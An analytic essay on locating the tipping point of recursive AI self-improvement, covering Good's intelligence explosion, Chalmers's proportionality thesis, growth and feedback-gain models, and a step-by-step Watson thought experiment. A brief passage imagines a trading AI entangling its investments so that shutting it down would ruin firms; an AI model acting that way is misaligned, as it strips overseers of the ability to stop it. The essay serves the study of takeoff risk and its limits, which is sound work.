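# Finding the tipping point of AI takeoff by adding self-improvement to narrow systems step by step

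## What the step-by-step method asks

In 2012 Alexander Kruel, a critic of the idea that self-improving AI could run out of control, asked at what point IBM's quiz-playing program Watson would threaten human survival if engineers gradually turned it into such an AI. His question suggests a way to test the idea. Researchers could take a real program with a limited job, add one self-improvement ability at a time, and look for the addition after which its progress stops levelling off.

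The process Kruel doubted is usually called an "intelligence explosion". Machines design better machines, which design still better ones, and they soon far exceed human ability. The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who made it several times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred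 before in any science", which does not require growth without limit.

Later writers quote a shorter version. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

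Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he never said how much better, or whether each improvement would make the next one larger or smaller. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing step as the argument's "most crucial assumption". He named it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it could fail. If a 10 percent improvement in one generation leads to a 5 percent improvement in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the whole series never adds more than about 21 percent to the first machine's ability. If each generation instead adds 10 percent, fifty generations multiply ability more than a hundredfold.

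Good considered in 1962 whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it had none. But diminishing returns can stop self-improvement even if any ceiling is far away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same correction to Good in economic terms, arguing that the explosion "may not follow" if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the process.

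There is little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Harris's *Summary*, a digest of a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports that Chalmers relied on a comparison between Alan Turing and the average person, in which a modest difference in design ability led to an enormous difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this example may show the thesis was true at one point, but an explosion needs it to stay true at every later stage. This is a strong objection, but it slightly overstates the requirement, because Chalmers had already noted that the thesis need only hold for one class of systems and for a limited number of generations. Someone still has to determine the size of the gains for particular systems, one generation after another.

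### Getting better, and getting better at getting better

A narrow system is a program built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or answering quiz questions. A system self-improves when it changes itself, or helps build its successor, and performs better as a result. Self-improvement is recursive when it also makes the system better at finding the next improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says that such a system "gets better at getting better".

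An imaginary draughts program shows the difference between getting better at a task and getting better at learning. The program judges a position by adding up points for features such as kings and control of the centre. After each game, it adjusts the point values slightly towards ones that would have predicted the result more accurately. It plays better every week, but the rule for adjusting the values never changes.

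Now suppose its programmers also let it experiment with the rule. It tries larger and smaller adjustments, or trains on its lost games twice, and keeps whichever method raised its strength fastest. The program is then improving how it learns as well as how it plays, so a week of practice in March may improve its play more than a week in January did.

On the definition above, the second program is at least a little recursive. Yampolskiy would be stricter. He classes most of what computer scientists call "learning to learn" as "non-recursive optimization", a phrase he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means that one component of a system improves another but does not itself change. The draughts program has such a component, the routine that compares learning rules. The programmers have therefore moved the fixed part (whatever the improvement loop cannot change) up one level,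 and they could keep moving it up for some time. So it is usually more informative to ask what remains fixed in a system than to ask whether the system is recursive.

Writers disagree about what "recursive" means. Cunningham and colleagues note that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost any technology, even hammers used to make hammers. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, but this assumes the conclusion in the definition. A program can get better at finding improvements and still face diminishing returns if improvements become scarce faster. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* criticizes the use of "self-improving AI" as "magic words" that explain everything.

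Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term where they can and speak of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The condition about outside inputs matters because a laboratory that doubles its computers every year may well see faster progress whether or not its AI's improvements are leading to further ones. Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction for single programs. A program that buys more memory of the kind it already has is no better at improving itself, but one that engineers a faster kind might be.

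### The procedure

It may seem odd to look for a runaway in programs that play games or answer quiz questions. But Chalmers observed that the path need not begin at human level. A system far less intelligent than a person would do, provided that it could improve itself or design successors and that each result could do the same again. He added that it is not obvious any such system exists. A step-by-step search is a way of looking for one:

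1. Choose a real system.
2. List what the system can change about itself, what is fixed, and who or what decides whether a change is an improvement.
3. Add one power of self-improvement and leave everything else alone.
4. Estimate the feedback gain, which is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next cycle.
5. If progress levels off, find out what stopped it.
6. Remove that limit and repeat from step 2.

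The second step includes the evaluator, the test or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. For the draughts program, this might be a hundred-game match against last week's version. The evaluator is easy to overlook because it does none of the improving, but a loop can only improve a system in ways its evaluator rewards. If the draughts program keeps whatever wins matches, nothing in the loop selects for skill at anything else.

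The method centres on the feedback gain. In Chalmers's fading series the gain is one half, because each improvement produces another half as large. If the gain stays below 1, the improvements die away unless somebody keeps supplying new ones from outside, but if it stays above 1, each improvement produces a larger one. The tipping point is the addition at which the gain passes 1.

A rough estimate can be easy to make. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes one for Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so they will make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop exists, but it is far too weak to matter. Google's search engine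 will keep improving, but nearly all of that progress comes from the people who work on it, and only the small speed-up counts toward the gain.

The figures for AI research as a whole are larger and much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on a standard index of AI capability raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate is that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising.

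Self-improvement loops stop for different reasons in different systems, so the fifth step requires an investigation. Harris lists several possible reasons from Thorstad's paper. The easy discoveries may run out. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because firms put much more money and staff into the research, while by one estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. One component that nobody can speed up may hold back all the others. Money or energy may run short, or the system may reach physical limits. Improvements may also translate poorly into performance, as when exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. A narrow task can also impose its own limit. Yampolskiy notes that draughts has a complete solution, and a program that has found it cannot play any better,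 however much it improves at learning.

A single measurement of the gain can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of a process until another part dominates. If a training run splits its computing equally between two stages, perfecting one of them can cut the total computing by at most half. A gain above 1 measured during a spurt might be mistaken for a tipping point, even if progress flattens a few months later. The estimate has to cover several cycles, and it should include some indication of how much room for improvement is left.

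*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives a large-scale example of removing a limit. In the narrowest loop, AI improves only software. If that loop is too weak for progress to accelerate, AI might also improve chip technology and, if that is still not enough, chip production. Forethought considers it more likely than not that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated either of the two narrower loops, and very likely that it would eventually do so with all three parts included. However, an addition that raises the gain may also lengthen the generation time, the time from an improvement to its use in finding the next. New software can be in use within days, but a new chip factory takes years, so a loop can pass the threshold and still be slow.

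### Three meanings of "tipping point"

People who ask when a system "tips" may mean any of three events. One is the gain passing 1. Another is what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system's own actions contribute more to its further improvement than people's work on it does. The third is the system becoming dangerous.

The crossover and the gain are easy to confuse. *Superintelligence 6* restates the crossover as the point where the "inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs", which concerns the share of inputs the project supplies itself. Its example is a Google whose products organise nearly everything its employees do, so making the products 10 percent better makes the employees almost 10 percent more productive. This example is about how strongly improvement feeds back, and even that does not determine the gain, because the next 10 percent may be much harder to find than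 the last.

A bank's engineers might hand over almost all the work of improving a share-trading program to the program itself. The program would then have passed the crossover, but if each month's improvement were half the size of the one before, its progress would be dying out.

Or suppose the engineers keep buying better market data, which adds 10 points a month to the program's score but doesn't make it better at improving itself. The program's own tuning adds a tenth of a point in the first month, and each improvement from tuning leads to one 1.2 times as large the next month. The gain on the tuning loop is above 1 from the start, yet the engineers contribute more than the program for the first 26 months.

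A program could become dangerous before either event. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined a trading AI that had arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful financial firms. Such a program would be hard to stop even if it never improved itself. Conversely, a program whose tuning got out of control inside a simulated market might not threaten anyone for a long time.

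Chalmers distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, which he labels G, from a capacity people care about, H. Programming skill might be an example of G, and the ability to build weapons or take over the world an example of H. If G explodes, H grows with it only to the extent that the two are correlated, and whether they are correlated is a separate question for each pair. Cunningham and colleagues similarly model "narrow" abilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, separately from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They find that narrow abilities can accelerate on their own.

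Kruel asked when Watson would become an existential risk, and why. Most models since then have been about the gain, and the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive has no term for harm. To answer Kruel's question from a gain above 1, one would also have to show that the growing ability brings dangerous abilities with it, and that nobody would interrupt the process on the way. A gain that stayed below 1 would not prove Watson safe either, because a program can do serious damage with the abilities it already has.

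## When self-improvement becomes unbounded: the mathematics

Chalmers's fading series is a geometric series with a feedback gain k of 0.5. If engineers make an improvement worth 1 point on a test of a program's ability, the total improvement is 1 + k + k² + k³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − k) if k stays fixed at a value below 1. A gain of 0.5 turns 1 point into 2, and a gain of 0.9 turns it into 10. At k = 1, every cycle adds another point, so the total grows without limit. At k = 1.2, the twentieth cycle alone adds about 38 points.

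A loop with a gain k below 1 can still be valuable. If the engineers supply one new point every cycle, a gain of 0.9 eventually yields 10 points a cycle. Small changes in k matter more as it approaches 1, since 0.95 yields 20 points and 0.99 yields 100. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal while k is still below 1.

The same sum describes a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that adding uranium can push the pile past the threshold without changing the physics, because each neutron has more atoms to hit on its way out. He thought an AI already improving itself slowly might pass its own threshold by acquiring thousands of times more computing power. If so, more of an existing resource could push a self-improvement loop past the threshold, just as a new ability could.

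In practice the gain will not stay fixed. *Why AI may not foom*, a post that argues against a rapid takeoff, gives the example of a program that runs at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency. It can double its efficiency only twice, so the gain falls to zero after the second doubling, even though it looked excellent after the first.

### When past improvements keep helping

In the series above, each improvement contributes only to the next one. But everything a system has gained so far may go on helping it improve, so most models make the speed of progress depend on its whole capability, A:

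dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on capability. Doubling A leaves the speed unchanged if p is 0, doubles it if p is 1, and multiplies it by about 2.8 if p is 1.5.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, illustrates the difference with savings. Someone who owns $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest and keeps the payments in a drawer gains $5,000 every year, so she has $350,000 after fifty years. This is growth with p = 0. If she reinvests 80 percent of the payments, her holdings grow by 4 percent a year, which is growth with p = 1. After fifty years her bonds are worth about $711,000, and she could spend the rest of the interest each year.

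To solve the equation, one divides both sides by A^p and adds up the time that each small rise in capability takes. With c = 1 and A = 1 at the start, three exponents give very different results:

| Exponent p | Capability at time t | At t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | none (infinite at t = 2) |

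With p = 1.5, capability quadruples by t = 1, again by t = 1.5 and again by t = 1.75. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many occur before t = 2. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If A starts at 1, the singularity occurs at t = 1/(c(p − 1)) for any p above 1, so lowering p to 1.1 delays it until t = 10.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a more general version. If p is above 1, a system that always improves at least as fast as the equation requires must reach infinity no later than the formula predicts. If p is 1 or less, it cannot reach infinity in finite time as long as the multiplier c stays bounded. This condition would fail if, for instance, a laboratory's computing power kept growing without limit.

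In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. A singularity in the model shows roughly when the model must stop working. Before then, the model may still fit well, as an exponential curve fits the early growth of an animal population that will later run short of food.

### Where the exponent comes from

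Ord shows how an exponent above 1 can come out of a fairly pessimistic model of research. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at the same time usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

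If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed technology's long exponential rise to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research as well as people can, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available. If C stays fixed, putting CA in place of L gives

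dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Handing the research to AI has added λ to the exponent. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, it rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and progress that would have slowed down in percentage terms now heads for a singularity.

The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. The exponent and the ratio are usually different numbers, though. In the example, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. Some papers use the letter r for the ratio, while Ord uses it for the exponent. Anyone who mistook the ratio of 1.5 for the exponent would predict a singularity at t = 2 instead of t = 5.

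The same algebra can describe a gradual handover. If human and AI researchers are interchangeable and AI supplies a share s of the total labour, the exponent at that moment is 1 − β + λs, which passes 1 when s exceeds β/λ, or 1/r. If r is 1.5, the tipping point comes when AI does two thirds of the research, after the crossover at one half. If r is 3, it comes when AI does one third. But if some tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back the rest, and the threshold will be higher.

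This model leaves out much of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Ord calls its outcome a "labour explosion" because it ends with a vast supply of researchers who are no cleverer than the first ones. He regards it as a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Whether r exceeds 1 for real AI research can only be determined by measurement.

### Must self-improvement fizzle or explode?

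In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts about whether AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In one of them, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky claimed that a process which feeds on itself should "peter out rapidly as improvements fail to yield further improvements, or else go FOOM". He thought a steady course between the two was unlikely because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

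The growth equation doesn't support this as a claim about the shape of the curve. Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, but any exponent between 0 and 1 also gives growth that has no ceiling and never explodes. With p = 0.5, capability in the earlier example reaches 36 at t = 10 and 2,601 at t = 100, although each doubling takes longer than the last. In Jones's model with AI researchers and λ = 0.6, p lies between 0 and 1 whenever β lies between 0.6 and 1.6, which is a wide range.

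The feedback gain helps explain how growth can avoid both outcomes. With p = 0.5, the capability at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9, so the successive improvements are 125, 78, 56 and 44 percent. Each improvement is smaller than the one before, so the gain is below 1. In the fading series the gain was constant, but here it climbs from 0.62 to 0.72 to 0.78 and approaches 1 without reaching it, and the improvements shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

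Measured in points instead of percentages, the same improvements are 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. They are growing, so the gain is above 1. Anyone who reports a feedback gain should therefore state the units. A gain of 1 corresponds to an exponent of 1 only if we measure improvements in percentages, as Chalmers did.

A better version of Yudkowsky's claim was about speed. Replying to a commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, he said the analysis amounted to predicting that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". Speed depends on c as well as p. If the unit of time in the example is an hour, growth with p = 0.5 takes capability from 1 to 36 before the end of a working day. If the unit is a century, nobody alive at the start will live to see capability reach 36. If the possible speeds range from hours to millennia, only a small part of that range would look gradual to people and still happen within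 their lifetimes.

The commenter replied that AI starts out tied to the human timescale. People will improve it, possibly for many years, and afterwards it will still depend on a human economy for its parts. This is a good objection, because a self-improvement loop would then start near its builders' pace. To miss the keyhole, the loop would have to speed up or slow down a great deal, so the argument again depends on the exponent.

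The commenter also asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff when he had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a rapid one. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis, for which it is easier to estimate the size of the region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth than to predict its exact path. The reply is fair in principle, but it works only if the region that leads to a gentle takeoff is small, and that region is not small in the growth equation.

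In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that most AIs would fizzle (they "won't hockey-stick"), and that a loop whose output is flat or bounded could stay stuck for a billion years. Hanson had offered the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to build better tools. The team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse and produced a working hypertext system, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Under both explanations, the team's own feedback gain was well below 1, so the example doesn't show whether AI would be different.

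In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later asked for more precise models. He proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on reinvesting intelligence and say which versions of its view the historical evidence would refute.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = cA^p, everything that grows faster than an exponential curve reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using powers of A. His main counterexample is

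dA/dt = A log A

Capability A here grows at a relative rate of log A. This rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it stays finite at every moment. If A starts at 2.7, it is about 15 at t = 1, 1,600 at t = 2 and 530 million at t = 3.

The reason is how long the climb takes. If capability A rises at speed f(A), a small rise dA takes time dA/f(A), and the total time is the sum of these from the starting level to infinity. For f(A) = A^1.5, starting at 1, the total is 2. For A log A the total has no limit, because the later stages do not pass quickly enough. Ord suggests that growth at A log A might occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other's work. He admits that the range of equations with this behaviour is narrow, and that duplicated work or scarcer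 ideas could easily push a real process out of it.

Ord's next result makes the range much wider. A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, but real systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, uses it in research and then trains the next one. Suppose each generation adds A² to the current capability, A. In continuous time, starting from 1, capability would reach infinity at t = 1. In steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and it remains finite after any finite number of steps.

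A singularity therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time approaches zero. Ord describes a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems take two years to design computers that are twice as fast, and then run on them. The next doubling takes one year, the one after takes half a year, and so on, so the systems complete infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. But the generation time has to shrink fast enough. If the steps take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total still grows without limit and there is no singularity, no matter how much each step adds.

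By contrast, the improvements don't need to grow. If the generation time keeps halving, adding one point per generation is enough for a singularity. Even shrinking improvements are enough, as long as their total grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. A new way of making chips takes decades to develop, and better training methods take months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and repeatedly improving it would soon stop helping if the model itself never changed.

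He finds the following sequence plausible. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed, until capability approaches some limit and levels off. This could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI only made research ten times as fast, a laboratory would make a decade of progress each year.

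Ord's results also limit what researchers can learn from measurements in a step-by-step search. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future relation between capability and speed, which researchers cannot determine from a few measurements. Ord would treat a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at whether the exponent was rising and how far the generation time could fall.

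The exponent also depends on the scale of measurement. If A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly, so the same progress has an exponent of 1 when measured by A and 0 when measured by log A. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent from records of benchmark scores, and claim that the estimate does not change under any order-preserving rescaling of the individual scores. Taking a logarithm preserves order, so their claim looks too strong.

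The presence of a singularity depends less on the choice of measure, because if A reaches infinity then so does log A. But a singularity can still be an artifact of the measure. If a program stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between mistakes would become infinite, even though its accuracy would only have reached 100 percent.

### What the gain is made of

To find a tipping point in a real laboratory, researchers need to know what the feedback gain consists of. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number R for improvements, much like the number that epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

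R = χa/σ

He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a rise of 0.1 means that a fixed set of research tasks costs about 10 percent less to complete. The three terms are:

- **a**, the recursive gain: how much a rise in capability would increase the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** (chi), the operational closure: the fraction of that increase, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
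- **σ** (sigma), the frontier hardness: how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances and the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose a = 1.2 and σ = 1, and capability rises by 0.1. The improvement could raise research productivity by about 12 percent, while the harder problems lower it by about 10 percent. If χ is 0.5, the actual gain is only about 6 percent, less than the loss, and R is 0.6. If χ is 0.9, the gain is about 10.8 percent, more than the loss, and R is 1.08.

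The AI model is the same in both cases, but the laboratory might have automated its testing, so that more of the model's useful suggestions reached its successor instead of waiting for somebody to review them. A change in the organisation around an AI can therefore cause a tipping point on its own. Burtsev adds that human involvement need not make χ low. People may evaluate and use AI-written research efficiently, while a fully autonomous system may produce work that fails every test.

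If χ, a and σ are constant and improvements feed back without delay, Burtsev's model reduces to the growth equation with p = 1 + χa − σ. Then χa corresponds to λ, σ corresponds to β, and R equals the returns ratio r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

### Why fast progress does not prove that R is above 1

Suppose a laboratory gets a small, lucky head start over the path it would otherwise have followed. Burtsev shows that the head start grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The overall speed of research does not affect which happens, because more computing power or staff brings both the benefits of the head start and the harder problems sooner, and in his basic model the two effects scale together.

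Two hypothetical laboratories both have σ = 1 and a delay of six months before an improvement helps with further research. The first has a huge budget and cuts the cost of its research tasks by about 63 percent a year, with R = 0.6. The second cuts its costs by only about 10 percent a year, with R = 1.08. A head start at the first laboratory would fade, while one at the second would grow, though at the present pace it would take about ninety years to double. Anyone comparing their benchmark scores would still pick the first as more likely to run away.

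Making the second laboratory faster would help only up to a point. A head start can never grow at a rate faster than log R divided by the delay. With R = 1.08 and a six-month delay, the head start takes at least four and a half years to double, however much computing power the laboratory buys. To go faster, the laboratory must raise R or shorten the delay. Burtsev's limit agrees with Ord's result, because in both, the generation time is a bottleneck that larger improvements or budgets cannot remove.

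Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for R to be above 1. To find out whether R is above 1, researchers would have to estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty separately over several cycles. Burtsev says existing evidence doesn't yet separate the two.

### How a finite frontier ends a runaway

R can also fall back below 1. Burtsev considers a research approach that cannot take capability past a limit X. In his model the frontier hardness is σ = β/(X − x), where x is the present capability and β sets how sharply the difficulty rises. Hardness doubles each time the remaining distance X − x halves, and it grows without bound near the limit, so R must fall towards zero as long as the feedback χa stays finite. With β = 2 and χa = 6, for example, R drops below 1 once X − x is less than 1/3.

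A temporary runaway can still change a great deal. Burtsev simulates several values of a with X = 1, β = 2 and a six-month delay, and lets χ rise from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grows. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), competence across many kinds of task, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. These positions are arbitrary. He sets the pace so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback.

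| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a = 3, R is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, so the runaway ends well before AGI. AGI still arrives about eleven years sooner than without feedback, and superintelligence about seventy-one years sooner. Part of this speedup comes from feedback while R is below 1, which also helps in the second row, where R never gets near the threshold. Nobody has measured a, β or the way χ rises, so these years are not forecasts and show only how much the outcome depends on those values.

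The limit X applies to a particular approach and need not be final. A new kind of AI architecture could raise it and push R above 1 again, so progress might consist of several runaways separated by slower periods. This makes levelling off a weaker result for the step-by-step method, since the system's loop may always have been too weak, or a strong loop may have used up what one approach could offer.

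Physical resources impose another limit. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI and that capacity grows at a rate of 25 percent a year. If capacity is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, building the rest takes almost sixteen years. In the scenario with a = 3, the software would be ready in about twelve. The hardware shortage delays deployment, but in this version of the model it does not change R.

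Jafari and colleagues look for physical limits that would rule out a singularity, starting from power supply, cooling, memory and the speed at which data can move. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, set a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. If every unit of improvement requires at least a fixed amount of computation, a fixed power supply limits the rate of improvement, and capability can grow at most linearly.

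Such a proof rules out infinite growth but may still allow a very large explosion. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits any computer but argued that his prediction would stand if the limits were far above the human brain. The thermodynamic limit is extremely high, but practical limits on electricity and chips would probably stop a runaway much earlier. Jafari and colleagues also propose lower, deliberate limits, such as a cap on a data centre's power or a rule that a system must pass an evaluation before it receives more computing power. These would work like the natural limits as long as operators kept enforcing them.

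## IBM Watson and the charge that the runaway argument is vague

Most of these models did not exist when Kruel asked his question about Watson. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked on making self-improving AI safe. Karnofsky concentrated on three objections. He mentioned others, but wrote that he would find the institute's case strong if those lesser objections were the only ones.

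Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, thought this conceded far too much and told Karnofsky so by email. He then posted the email in the online discussion, where a commenter had just accused him of vagueness and challenged him to name a "crazy or unfounded belief". If somebody gradually turned Watson into a seed AI (a program built to improve itself), Kruel asked, "at which point would it become an existential risk and why?" He said believers "can't answer that at all".

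He had asked similar questions in an earlier post. He wondered what the expert systems of the day, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, lacked that would let them quickly become vastly superhuman in their narrow fields. He also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017.

Kruel also put questions to AI researchers. In his March 2012 post *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he quoted an answer from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg thought it possible that even the best algorithms would gain less and less intelligence from additional computing power, which is a specific reason why self-improvement might level off.

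### How Watson answered a question

Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Contestants on the show hear a clue and must name what it describes. Watson had no internet connection and kept about 200 million pages of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other text in memory. It usually took about three seconds to answer a clue.

Watson first identified what kind of thing the clue asked for, such as a city or an author. Then it searched its library in several ways and collected up to a few hundred candidate answers. Dozens of small programs scored each candidate, with each program using one type of evidence. One might check whether the candidate was the right kind of thing, and another how closely a passage about the candidate matched the clue. Watson multiplied the scores by weights, added them up and converted the total into a confidence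 between 0 and 1. If its confidence in the best candidate was high enough, it pressed the buzzer.

IBM ran Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers, and a statistical procedure chose the weights that best separated right candidate answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a toy version of Watson has only two scoring programs, one for whether a candidate is the right type of answer and one for how well a passage supports it. The clue is "This author published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818". The toy version has learned to give the first score a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 4. It adds the weighted scores, subtracts 3 to get a total t, and calculates its confidence as 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

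| Candidate | Right type | Passage support | Total t | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| Percy Shelley | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Victor Frankenstein | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

If the weight on type fell to 0, Victor Frankenstein would stay at 0.55 and Percy Shelley would drop to 0.14. The real Watson made a famous mistake of this kind when it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's researchers explained that it had learned to give little weight to category names, which are often loose hints on *Jeopardy!*.

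Watson learned its weights, but IBM's researchers wrote the scoring programs, chose the library and decided when to retrain. To convert Watson gradually into a seed AI, researchers would give it these jobs one at a time.

### Five additions to Watson

The following is a thought experiment with invented figures, since IBM never built these versions of Watson.

The smallest addition would let Watson refit its own weights after every game, using the correct answers the host reads out. It would weigh evidence better, while the scoring programs, the library and the fitting procedure stayed fixed. If Watson gets 80 percent of clues right and the best possible weights would get 82 percent, this addition can add at most two percentage points. Each new game would also tend to improve the weights less than the last. Better weights don't help Watson find still better ones, because the correct answers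 come from the show, so the feedback gain is about zero.

Next, Watson could select its own training material. It might train on the kinds of clue it most often gets wrong, and add books on subjects where it rarely finds a good candidate answer. This loop has a little feedback, since a better Watson may be better at identifying its own weaknesses. But if the library already contains the answers to 95 percent of clues, new books can help with only the remaining 5 percent. People would also have to supply correct answers for the practice clues. If Watson marked its own work, a version that classed Toronto as an American city would mark that answer as correct, and would then give more weight to the evidence that produced the error.

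The third addition lets Watson rewrite its scoring programs, which is a larger jump than the word "gradually" in Kruel's question suggests. A program that answers quiz questions can't write software, so engineers would have to add an editor that proposes changes to the code, tests them on old clues and keeps those that raise the score. This could improve Watson beyond the limits of its original scoring programs. But the editor itself would stay fixed, and a higher quiz score would not make it better at writing code. As it ran out of obvious improvements, more of the changes it kept would have raised the score only by chance. If the test wrongly approves one useless change in forty, a thousand useless proposals will add about twenty-five useless changes to Watson's code.

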